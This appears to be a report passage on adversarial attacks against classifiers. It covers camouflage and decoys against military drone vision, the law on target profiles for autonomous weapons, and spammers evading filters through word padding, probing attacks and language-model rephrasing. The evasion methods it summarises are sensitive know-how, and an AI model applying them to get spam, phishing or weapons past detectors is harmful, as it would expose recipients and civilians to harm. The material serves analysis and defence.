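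A defender does better with features that are hard to fake. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied this for uncrewed boats, which an attacker can disguise as fishing boats or yachts. A shore camera assigns each boat to a class, a radar measures how it moves, and the defence checks whether a boat of that class would normally move that way. Reifschneider replaced the last part of recorded tracks from real, harmless vessels with simulated attacks. Among boats labelled as recreational that then headed straight for the target at 15 to 20 knots, checking speed alone flagged 12%, while checking how fast the boat was closing in on the target flagged 94–95%.

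An attacker can still get past both checks by going slowly, but he then needs at least 31 minutes to reach the target from six nautical miles away, which gives the defender more time to look. If he turns towards the target late, the warning can shrink to about a minute. The two checks together also flagged 4.9% of harmless traffic and 12.3% of recreational boats, which would mean many false alarms on a sunny weekend.

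The same reasoning should apply in the air. A lens can imitate a Shahed's radar echo, but a propeller-driven Gerbera can hardly imitate a jet flying at 600 km/h. Russia could build jet-powered decoys, though they would cost more. Spammers who adapt to filters face a similar choice between disguises that leave the message intact and ones that spoil it.

### Stripes on trucks

In late May 2026, pictures appeared online of Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks covered in white patterns, some in zebra stripes and others in leaf-like swirls. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the paint extended over the wheels and tyres. Ukraine had stepped up its drone attacks on Russian supply trucks up to 200 km behind the front. Some of its drones, including the US-made Hornet, use image recognition to help find targets.

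The pattern goes back to the "dazzle" paint that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. On the trucks, it is meant to confuse image-recognition algorithms. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that developers train an algorithm on a very large number of labelled pictures, from which it learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with the labels. If all the trucks in those pictures were plain green, greenness may have become one of the proxy features. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the training images. In this report's terms, a striped truck is a novel instance, though a human observer can plainly see that it is still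 a truck.

Hiding with paint is easier than passing for something else, because paint only has to disturb enough of the features that a system looks for, while a decoy has to match them. Reifschneider's results fit this. He also tested adversarial patches, printed patterns that a computer has optimized to confuse a detector, by adding them digitally to pictures of hostile boats. The patches hid the boat in up to 29% of attempts, and less often when the attacker knew less about the detector. No patch got a hostile boat labelled as a harmless one in any of the 420 configurations.

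Russia used the same trick in 2023, when it laid tyres on the wings of its bombers. A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane with tyres on top. Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete.

### Whether the paint works

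There is much less evidence for the paint than for the decoy drones. Newdick wrote that its effect remained to be seen, and no published count seems to compare how often Ukrainian drones hit striped trucks and plain ones. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana, notes that even one of the Russian bloggers who spread the pictures thought the paint unlikely to affect modern algorithms. In the same report, Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, points out that Ukrainian drones reportedly also carry thermal cameras, and that stripes do not change how a truck looks in infrared.

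People remain involved in most of these attacks. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes a strike. The Hornet's operator reportedly chooses an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then attacks it without further guidance. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) describes battlefield drones as still flown by remote operators. If so, the paint can help mainly during the search, when an operator watching several drones may never look at a truck that the software has not flagged. But an operator who does look will spot a zebra-striped truck more easily than a green one, so the paint could put the driver in more danger, depending on how much of the searching the software does.

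The claims about dummies on the ground have a similar weakness. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reports that Russian troops put a visible dummy launcher near better-hidden real weapons and disguised a wrecked tank as the one that had been firing. When those tricks work, they fool people watching a video feed. Maurin proposes designing decoys to mislead automated classifiers too, but he writes that this effect is "my proposal, not an observed result". He also has a commercial interest in the idea, since he founded a company that develops decoys. To his credit, he states both facts openly.

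Laboratory tests have measured the effect of other kinds of camouflage. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, all without camouflage. They scored it from 0 to 100 on how well it located each vehicle and named its type. It scored 86.6 on plain vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Among the camouflaged vehicles, it scored 54.1 on those covered with branches and leaves, 60.4 on those under netting, and 75.4 on those with multi-spectral camouflage, which changes the surface but leaves most of the outline visible.

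Paint changes only the surface of a truck, so a striped truck may trouble a detector less than one under a pile of branches. But dazzle patterns break up the visible outline, which could make them more effective than the coverings in this test. The vehicles in the photographs were mostly close and easy to see, and the hard part was telling one turreted vehicle from another. A drone that only has to find military trucks might lose less accuracy. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) found that patterns generated to fool one detector also lowered the performance of others, in tests that were mostly digital. It seems that a change of appearance can badly hurt the performance of a detector that wasn't trained on it, and that nobody outside the two armies knows how well these stripes work.

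### Retraining on the stripes

Humphreys expects any particular paint job to have a "brief shelf life". Ukraine would have to retrain its classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, after which Russia could change the pattern and the cycle would start again. While the Gerbera's lens removes a difference between two things, the stripes add one that a camera records clearly. Newdick suggests that developers could teach drones to hunt for the pattern, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it. The drones would then be using the disguise as a proxy feature for a Russian truck.

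Russia can paint a new pattern in an afternoon, and Newdick thinks it is unclear how hard it would be to keep up with an endless supply of them. Work by Stein and colleagues suggests that developers may not need to collect thousands of new photographs, which sounds much slower than painting. The researchers used an image-editing model to add camouflage to the pictures they already had, and mixed the results into the training data. The detector's score rose from 54.1 to 74.2 on foliage and from 60.4 to 74.8 on netting, although its training data contained no real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Its score on plain vehicles did not fall.

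The method failed at first on multi-spectral camouflage, where the score fell from 75.4 to 70.9. The editing model had probably been trained on few pictures of such material and drew it badly. After the researchers tuned the editing model on 14 pairs of images, the detector reached 76.5. Zebra stripes are easy to describe in words, so Ukraine could probably generate thousands of images of striped trucks without waiting for photographs, and try patterns that Russia has not used yet. But the best training mix recovered less than half of the score the detector had lost to camouflage overall, reaching 69.9, compared with 86.6 on plain vehicles.

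Retraining can also endanger uninvolved civilians. Marijan warns that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag things that look similar, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. The Ukrainian drones search for targets on roads that civilian and military vehicles share, so a system could flag a striped delivery van. For this reason, De Cubber wants targeting systems to stay tightly constrained, and says that a detector trained on military buses should not extend that class to school buses. But a detector that requires a close match to its training images is also easier to defeat by repainting a vehicle.

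## International rules on the classes a weapon may be told to attack

If soldiers take over a school bus to reach the front, it becomes a lawful target under international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. Once they hand it back, it is a civilian vehicle again. The law often depends on facts like these, which cameras and heat sensors pick up poorly if at all. Even a detector that never confuses a school bus with a military bus therefore cannot identify which buses an army may lawfully attack. Since 2014, governments have been discussing at the UN how this law should apply to weapons that strike without a person choosing each target.

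### Tanks, hotels and bridges

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, allows attacks on objects only if they are "military objectives". To qualify, an object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The treaty classifies all other objects as civilian.

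| Why the object counts | Example | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | A tank, a warship or a military radar | What kind of thing it is |
| Location | A hill | How the position matters to the fighting |
| Purpose | A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross | What the enemy intends to do |
| Use | A hotel housing troops, or a house serving as a command post | What people are doing with it now |

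The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that would let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature. It gives its reasons in the position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). The person who activates such a weapon does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where, and so has to judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. A tank will probably still be a lawful target in six hours, but a house with officers inside may not be, because they can leave.

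A target profile also cannot capture the relevant facts. A command post can look exactly like the house next door. Designers could use radio traffic or parked cars as proxy features, but a taxi firm has those too. Purpose is even harder to capture because it depends on the enemy's intentions, and the ICRC thinks the signs of those intentions vary too much to standardize. It contrasts a weapon that responds to the signature of a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one that targets the kind of utility truck soldiers use, which fleeing civilians may also be driving.

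Better sensors and machine learning may eventually solve this problem for use, since a system that watched a house for a week could learn a lot about who works there. They seem less likely to solve it for purpose, which human analysts also find hard to judge. The legal scholar Diego Mauri, whom Aurel Sari of the University of Exeter cites in a paper discussed below, calls a similar argument "ultimately" a technological objection that machine learning may overtake.

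The restriction would stop these weapons from attacking some lawful targets, such as ordinary lorries that an enemy was using to move ammunition. This disadvantage is limited, because an army could still attack the lorries with a weapon whose operator picks the target.

A weapon under this restriction could still misidentify its targets. Incoming missiles are military by nature, and the Patriot battery in Kuwait still classed a friendly Tornado as one. The ICRC addresses such errors separately, saying that an attack on a type of military vehicle is indiscriminate, and so unlawful, if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. The imaginary heat-seeking weapon would fail this test even though it was right 97% of the time near the front, because about 5 of the 100 civilian vehicles there would set it off. The law allows some incidental harm to civilians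 near a target, but this weapon would be aiming at the civilian vehicles themselves.

### Moyes's rules for target profiles

In a 2019 paper for Article 36, Richard Moyes suggests rules for the profiles themselves. Most are options that states could adopt. The first would prohibit profiles that represent people in any form.

The reason is partly moral. A weapon with such a profile kills someone for producing a certain pattern of data, and Moyes objects to this whether the person is a soldier or a civilian. The ICRC also wants a ban, and adds a practical reason. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a soldier's status can change within seconds. Sensor data from a man laying down his rifle may look much like data from a man about to shoulder it. States also disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France take it as surrender, while the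 United States and Canada take it as a wish to negotiate.

Moyes considers a weaker rule, which would allow profiles of people in places from which an army has excluded all civilians. That would remove most civilian false positives but would not protect the wounded soldier. If states chose it anyway, he would want them also to ban profiles based on age, race, gender or other social identities, including those that pick up such features by accident from training data. People already use such proxies. In 2012 The New York Times reported that the US government counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later cleared them. A presidential aide called that account a "wild oversimplification".

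Another rule would prohibit profiles that change while the weapon is in use, because the commander's legal judgement would have been about a profile that no longer exists. The rule would allow changes between uses if somebody had approved them and the commander understood them.

Moyes also proposes a duty to understand the profile, including which civilian things fall within it. A commander would have to know what the sensor values mean in practice, but not the values themselves. This duty could rule out many machine-learned profiles. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and it names machine learning as a likely cause.

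A weapon can meet one of these requirements without meeting another. Nobody can list the features that a trained vehicle detector relies on, but testers can measure its error rate, and a commander could predict its behaviour fairly well in a place that resembled the test. Decoys and new vehicles would make that prediction less reliable, which is a good reason to want an explanation too. But understanding a weapon is not enough by itself, since pressure mines are well understood and still kill farmers.

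The remaining rules concern use. Commanders would have to limit the area, duration and number of strikes so that they could still make the required legal judgements close enough to the time of the attack. Suppose 100 civilian vehicles an hour drive past a weapon that triggers on 5% of them. It will trigger on about 5 in an hour and 120 in a day, if it has the ammunition. Limiting it to one hour or a single strike prevents most of that harm without improving the profile.

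Moyes sets no figures for these limits, arguing that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary and that the technologies vary too much. But states have accepted arbitrary figures before. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a weapon with target-seeking submunitions from its ban only if it contains fewer than ten and meets several other conditions.

### Profiles of things to spare

To spare ambulances, a weapon needs a profile of them, and that profile can be wrong like any other. Moyes objects to profiles of things to spare even if the weapon recognizes ambulances well.

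The law presumes that things are civilian unless there is evidence that they are not. A list of protected profiles reverses this in practice, because it protects only what the designers thought to include and the sensors can recognize. Civilians then have to look like something on the list to be spared, and a family in an unmarked van has no emblem to display. If fighters learn that a red cross stops certain weapons, they have a reason to paint one on their own trucks, which would endanger real ambulances.

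Adding an exception can only shrink the trigger set, so a weapon with the exception hits no more civilians than the same weapon without it if the army uses both in the same way. But Moyes expects that commanders would feel freer to use the weapon with the exception in places they knew little about. Suppose the exception spares 10% of the civilians whom the weapon would otherwise hit. If the army then uses the weapon twice as often, it hits 80% more civilians than before (2 × 0.9 = 1.8). An increase in use of just over 11% would cancel the benefit.

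No evidence shows how much use would rise, so the objection rests on a plausible guess about behaviour. As a remedy, Moyes sensibly proposes that commanders should not count on the exception when they estimate the harm to civilians. The army could then keep the feature without treating it as permission. He is less worried about a ship's missile-defence system that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, provided that people supervise it as closely as before. There are few kinds of protected object at sea, and they are easy to recognize.

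The objection applies only to some sorts of abstention. "Fire at hot engines unless you see an ambulance" makes firing the default, while "fire only if you are nearly certain that this is a tank" makes holding fire the default. The second instruction protects the unmarked van even if nobody has described it.

### Whether a "specific military objective" can be a class

Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks that are not directed at a "specific military objective". Lawyers disagree about whether an instruction to destroy any enemy tank in a valley, which names a class, is specific enough. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that some accept a class of targets, while others insist that an autonomous weapon must be directed at one particular target. The report drew on proposals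 by states and on a workshop of 27 legal experts, held under a rule that keeps speakers anonymous, and its summary does not say who holds which view.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reads the phrase as referring to an individual object, and cites an appeal judgment in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević. The judges would not treat attacks as lawful merely because of the character of the zones where they took place, and looked instead at who was targeted in each incident. Moyes, in a 2016 paper that Sari quotes, also requires an individual objective, and adds that a human must apply legal judgement to the attack on it. If that means a person must pick out each tank, it rules out every weapon that finds its own targets.

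The ICRC's text falls between the two readings. It counts each time a weapon selects and strikes an object as a separate attack, which favours the individual reading. It also rejects the sweeping classification of objects in advance, with a partial exception for those that are military by nature. But it would let people send a weapon after a type of submarine without knowing which submarine it will find. So a class can serve as the instruction, as long as each object the weapon strikes is a lawful target.

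That reading seems the most workable. If any class counted as specific enough, "vehicles" would qualify, and the word "specific" would exclude very little. Requiring a person to choose each individual object would forbid a ship's automatic defence against missiles, which few states would accept.

### When the duty to verify a target ends

People who plan or decide on an attack must also do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. They can do this before an artillery strike on a known building, but when they switch on a weapon that searches for its own target, they have no individual object to check.

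Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law allows an attack on that kind of object, and confirming that this particular object is the one the decision covers. Someone can know that rocket launchers are military without knowing whether the shape on the screen is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The duty to verify therefore lasts until a person or machine has identified the individual object.

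Before launching the Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and load a library of their signals. The drone then circles over an area, compares the signals it receives with the library and dives on a match. If the radar switches off before impact, the attack stops. The machine therefore identifies members of a class that people have already judged lawful to attack. Sari thinks this identification is harder to trust when a machine recognizes targets by learned visual features, because those features may not track what makes an object a lawful target.

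Sari reads the ICRC as requiring people to complete verification when they activate a weapon, which is impossible because there is nothing yet to verify. Anyone who insists that only humans may make legal assessments would then have to conclude that all autonomous weapons are unlawful, a view the ICRC does not hold.

The position paper partly supports this reading. It says that humans must make the legal assessments and can make them only before activation. But it also says that people must collect and analyse information up to the launch and, "to the extent feasible, during the conduct of the attack", a clause Sari omits when quoting the sentence. Since the ICRC dates the start of an attack from activation, that clause covers the time when the weapon is searching. The ICRC also says that advance instructions are not enough by themselves, and it asks for supervision so that people can call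 off an attack. Calling off an attack involves a legal assessment, so these passages are hard to reconcile with the claim that assessments can be made only before activation. Sari has found an inconsistency, but the ICRC does not say that the duty ends when the weapon is activated.

The ICRC also has an answer to the point about individual objects. Let T be the trigger set, A everything the weapon might meet in its area while it is active, and M the lawful targets at the moment of a strike. The user has to ensure that

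T ∩ A ⊆ M

or in words, that everything there which could trigger the weapon is a lawful target. If so, the user knows that the object it strikes will be lawful without knowing which object that will be, just as someone who has checked that every ball in a bag is red knows the colour of the next one drawn. The limits on area, time and type of target are ways of making the condition true. It may hold in a stretch of sea that contains only warships, but it will almost never hold in a town.

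Sari would allow a machine to do all four tasks if it can do them well enough and the military benefit outweighs any likely harm to civilians. People must take part where they can feasibly verify better than the machine, unless the consequences of delay would be too serious. On this view, a machine that holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level would comply with the presumption that objects are civilian.

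But at the same level of confidence in the match, a target is less likely to be military where military targets are rare. Somebody still has to keep the weapon out of such places, so the ICRC's limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate remain necessary even if Sari is right about the law.

### The UN talks in 2026

A group of government experts has been drafting a text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. Its draft of 5 June 2026, as Sari quotes it, covers lethal weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. A weapon still meets this definition if people chose the set of potential targets or described their characteristics, but not if the people responsible for the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

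The difference between a class and a specific group therefore matters. Six trucks that a scout has found on a road are presumably a specific group, while "enemy trucks" is a class. "The trucks now in that village" could be either if nobody has counted them. Some delegations also worry that a weapon might fall outside the definition merely because an operator approves whatever it proposes. Others fear that a broad definition would cover homing missiles that armies already use lawfully.

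The June draft refers to existing law on what such weapons may attack, including the duty to distinguish civilian from military objects. It also requires human judgement and control, though not constant direct control. Sari complains that it does not say which parts of target selection people may hand over to a machine. The talks had already considered restricting target profiles in 2019, when a draft by the group's chair, which Moyes quotes, said that constraints on target profiles, time and movement could make weapons more predictable, but would not generally ensure compliance on their own. The experts adopted a later text in September 2026, so the June wording is not final.

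On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft the text, and governments left open whether it will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC had asked states to finish negotiating binding rules by 2026. Even on schedule, the text will not be finished until late 2028, and until then armies will have to work out from existing law which classes they may tell a weapon to attack.

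## Spam filters and senders who adapt to them

Whether an email is spam often depends on facts outside the email, such as whether the recipient asked for it, and people disagree about which of those facts matter. A mail provider therefore has much the same problem as an army trying to tell whether a house holds enemy officers. Spammers also study the filter and change what they send, much as makers of military decoys adapt to the enemy.

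### One newsletter, two recipients

Mail administrators often define spam as unsolicited bulk mail. The main US statute, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, instead covers any message whose primary purpose is commercial advertising, even if it goes to only one person. Companies may send these messages without consent as long as they identify the sender and subject honestly, give a postal address, and stop when someone opts out. People who press a "report spam" button usually count any mail they don't want as spam.

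Suppose a garden centre sends a newsletter to every customer who ticked a box at the till. Anna reads it every month. Ben ticked the same box but has forgotten, and he reports the newsletter as spam.

| Message | Unsolicited bulk mail? | Breaks the US statute? | Unwanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newsletter, to Anna | No | No | No |
| The newsletter, to Ben | No | No | Yes |
| An honest advertisement with a working opt-out, to a million strangers | Yes | No | Usually |
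| A charity's appeal to a million strangers | Yes | No, because it is not commercial | Depends on the person |
| A sales pitch with a misleading subject line, to one stranger | No | Yes | Probably |

Anna and Ben receive identical emails, so a filter that looks only at the message has to classify both copies the same way. If 30% of subscribers feel as Ben does, that filter will be wrong, by the third definition, about at least 30% of the copies, however well its makers train it. A separate filter for each person could do better, but each filter would need a lot of labelled mail from that person.

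The word "spam" does not convey the class very well, even to a strong language model. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025), Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray had Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro sort 23,100 emails into phishing, spam and valid mail. Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away passwords, money or access. Most of the emails were machine-written variants of 3,300 real ones. Given only the subject and body, Gemini classified just 33 phishing emails as valid, but it recognized only 29% of the spam, and Qwen recognized 25%. Adding the sender, links and attachments helped both models with phishing but lowered the share of spam they recognized, to 25% for Gemini and 19% for Qwen.

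Toth and colleagues attribute the low scores on spam to the thin boundary between spam and valid mail. Modern inboxes have a tab for promotions and keep the spam folder for aggressive marketing and mail that fits nowhere else. The scores therefore partly reflect disagreement between the models and the people who labelled the emails, many of which came from old public collections. Phishing is easier to describe to a model because almost no one wants it.

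### Multiplying the evidence of single words

A naive Bayes filter learns from labelled mail how often each word appears in spam and in honest mail. Dividing the first frequency by the second gives the word's likelihood ratio, so a word with a ratio of 20 is 20 times as common in spam. For a new message, the filter starts from the prior odds, which are the odds of spam before anyone looks at the words, and multiplies them by the ratio for each word:

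odds of spam = prior odds × ratio of word 1 × ratio of word 2 × …

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the prior odds are even, and a message contains "prize", "unclaimed" and "wire", which are 20, 10 and 5 times as common in spam as in honest mail. The odds that it is spam are then 1,000 to 1. Now the sender adds a line containing "agenda", "draft", "Thursday", "attached" and "regards", each of which is four times as common in honest mail as in spam. Together, these five words divide the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, leaving 0.98 to 1. The filter now rates the message as slightly more likely to be honest than spam, although any reader can see that it still offers an unclaimed prize.

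The filter is "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence. In office mail, "agenda", "draft" and "attached" tend to appear together, so finding all three should count for less than three independent clues. The filter gives each its full weight, which makes padding spam with such words more effective than it should be.

A cautious filter is easier to beat. Losing an honest email is usually worse than receiving a spam, so an administrator might block only messages whose odds of being spam are above 99 to 1. Two added words are then enough to get a spam through, because they lower its odds from 1,000 to 1 to 62.5 to 1. A higher share of spam makes the filter harder to beat. If 80% of mail is spam, the odds start at 4 to 1, and a sender who has to get them below even needs a sixth word. *"In vivo" spam filtering* points out that the amount of spam differs between addresses and its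 share of mail changes over time. A filter that does better than another when 80% of mail is spam may do worse when 40% is.

### Filtering as a game

Naive Bayes filters worked well at first, until spammers learned to pad their messages. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models the resulting contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The classifier gains a point for each correct label, loses a point for each spam it passes, and loses at least ten for each legitimate message it blocks. The adversary gains 20 points for each spam that gets through and loses points for every change he makes, for instance one point per added word. He finds the changes that would get a message past the filter for the fewest points, and makes them only if he would lose less than he would gain.

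The classifier's best response is to work backwards from each message that looks legitimate. It calculates which blocked spam messages the adversary would have changed into exactly that message, and counts the probability of those originals as evidence of spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested an ordinary naive Bayes filter and an adversary-aware one on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages the list had received. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When the adversary could add words, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the adversary replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adversary-aware one missed 164.

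These results are close to a best case, because the classifier had exact information about the adversary's costs and methods, while the adversary believed he still faced the ordinary filter. The adversary-aware filter also sometimes treated blatant spam words as evidence that a message was legitimate, on the assumption that a clever spammer would have disguised them. That inference would be risky with real mail, since many spammers don't disguise them.

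When the two sides kept taking turns, the game never reached a stable state. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail, and the filter learned that those words now appeared in spam. Once the spammer stopped using them, they became typical of legitimate mail again, and the spammer went back to using them. Ordinary distribution shift does not depend on what the filter has learned, so it does not produce this cycle.

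### How many words a spammer needs

The adversary in that game can read every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well a spammer could do with less information. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that users of Microsoft's Hotmail email service had labelled before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first eight days of May. Both filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, add up a weight for each word, but maximum entropy training chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible.

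The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the spammer finds words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | Test emails sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares public texts with spam | 112 | 149 | None |
| Tests words on the filter and takes the first that work | 59 | 20 | About 3,100 and 4,300 |
| Tests words on the filter and looks for the best | 29 | 9 | About 62,000 and 69,000 |

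Adding random dictionary words to spam made things worse for the spammer, because so much spam already contained random words. Lowd and Meek thought it would be reasonable for a spammer to send 60,000 test emails, or even 100,000, to get 10 million spam messages through.

On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But it was much easier to defeat once the spammer could run tests, because it gave some words very large weights. Someone choosing between the filters by their accuracy on ordinary mail would have picked the one that was easier to defeat.

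In a further test, in which the spammer could add up to 100 words to each message, naive Bayes blocked 63% to 87% less spam, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters with 5,000 extra messages, in which the spam was padded, and weighted these more heavily than the old ones. Both filters recovered fully, but the spammer in the retest was still using the same lists of words. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster than a spammer's search for new ones.

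Retraining can also hurt honest senders. Suppose "meeting" appears in 20% of honest mail and 5% of spam, a spam-to-honest ratio of 1/4. If spammers start adding it to half of their messages, it will appear in about 52% of spam, and the ratio will rise to 2.6. If a naive Bayes filter learned that ratio for five words, it would put the odds that an honest invitation containing all five was spam at about 125 to 1. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an experiment in which an attack similarly biased the filter towards calling mail spam, raising its false positive rate. The experimenters proposed ignoring common words as one countermeasure.

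### Old spam in new words

Padding leaves the suspicious words in place, but a language model can write the same offer without them. Josten and Weis (2024) tested this in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrase spam that SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, had caught. With only the basic headers kept, 101 of 137 rephrased messages (74%) got through. With the original headers, which include technical details about a message and the route it took, only 107 of 1,135 (9%) did. Swapping individual spam words for milder ones got less than half a percent through. Rephrasing with GPT-3.5 Turbo cost 0.17 cents per email.

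The 74% figure calls for caution because SpamAssassin had already missed 91% of the spam with basic headers before anyone rephrased it, so the 137 messages were part of a small remainder. The spam was also about 20 years old, and nobody retrained the filter. Still, the gap between 74% and 9% suggests that a filter should not rely on wording alone. Senders can change their wording very easily, whereas the servers that pass a message along write some of its headers.

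*Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) found that the filters of Gmail and the security company Proofpoint performed worse on phishing emails that had been rephrased. It proposes adding rephrased and newly generated phishing emails to the training data, and reports that this helped three machine-learning filters. This remedy suits the problem because the intended class hasn't changed and a defender can produce new wordings about as easily as a spammer can.

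Filters can also look for signs of machine writing. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025) reports 96% accuracy from features such as the number of commands, the density of clauses and the use of "I" and "we". Style is a proxy for phishing, and it will probably become less reliable because honest people also have language models write their emails.

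### Filters trained on one collection and tested on another

Changes in spam mostly cause false negatives, but honest mail changes too, and that mostly causes false positives. If a company starts emailing its staff sign-in codes and requests to confirm their accounts, a filter trained on older mail may block them, even though no spammer has done anything new. Fixing this requires examples of the new honest mail rather than more examples of spam.

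Many tests change the phishing and the honest emails together. For *E-PhishGen*, Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 16,616 emails in English, Italian and German to invented employees of invented companies. Half were phishing. Filters did much worse on these emails than on the usual collections. Toth and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at up to 40 percentage points for older kinds of filter trained on the old collections. Because the honest emails were also new, and some were in languages that the old collections hardly contain, the drop doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from better phishing.

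Pajola and colleagues also trained filters on one existing collection at a time and tested them on the others. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged messages that are phishing with the share of phishing caught, and equals 1 for a perfect filter. Logistic regression trained on the CEAS collection scored 0.98 on other CEAS mail but only 0.32 on the SpamAssassin collection. The scores of DistilBERT, a small language model, dropped less. When trained on the TREC collection, it scored 0.99 on other TREC mail and an average of 0.14 lower on the other collections.

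Training on seven collections and testing on the eighth recovered much of the lost performance. A simple neural network scored between 0.89 and 0.98 on the collection left out of its training, although its score on mail from its training collections fell from 0.98 to 0.92. Some of this recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the eight collections include two versions each of two sources, so when one version was left out, the other was still in the training data. More varied training data also did not help every filter. DistilBERT scored only 0.46 on the SpamAssassin collection after training on the other seven.

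### Old training mail and newer test mail

Collections can differ for reasons other than age. In *AURA*, Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026) tested age more directly. They trained a filter on synthetic emails and on real ones mostly from 2010 or earlier, then tested it on phishing and spam collected at bait addresses from 2015 to 2025. Its F1 score fell from 0.986 on mail like its training data to 0.950 on the phishing and 0.944 on the spam.

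That small drop makes the old training mail look slightly better than it was, because part of the system checks links and had learned from links collected as late as 2025. The score for the part that reads only the text fell from 0.950 to 0.918 and 0.909. The full system also did worse on recent phishing, catching 99.3% of the phishing from 2017 but 91.3% of that from 2025. On the spam, it did worst in 2019 and showed no steady decline.

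The larger problem is that all the honest mail came from Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A filter that treated modern-looking mail as spam would have done very well on this test. The Enron mail was probably also easy to classify, since Pajola and colleagues found that DistilBERT trained on TREC scored 0.98 on it, and Berjawi and colleagues also trained on TREC mail. Even so, their reported precision and recall imply that the filter flagged about 6% of the honest messages.

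*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested a filter for text messages on a newer, independent collection of scam texts. The filter performed strongly, even on the 61 messages (6.7%) least like the spam it had learned from. But the newer collection contained only spam, so the test could not reveal any false positives.

Researchers test filters on new spam more than on new honest mail, partly because spam is easier to collect. Anyone can gather it by publishing a bait address and waiting, but honest mail is private, and few people will let strangers publish theirs. We can therefore learn a fair amount from the tests about how filters handle new spam, but very little about how much new honest mail they block.

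One study of phishing links avoids this problem, because legitimate links are much less private than legitimate emails. In *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, Fernando and Komninos (2026) took about 10,000 links from each of four datasets spanning 2016 to 2024. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on features such as the characters in a link and whether it redirects.

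| Trained on links from | Tested on links from | Phishing links caught | Honest links flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 86.3% | 10.8% |
| 2016 | 2024 | 56.9% | 19.3% |
| 2021 | 2021 | 78.4% | 16.9% |
| 2021 | 2024 | 68.9% | 19.7% |

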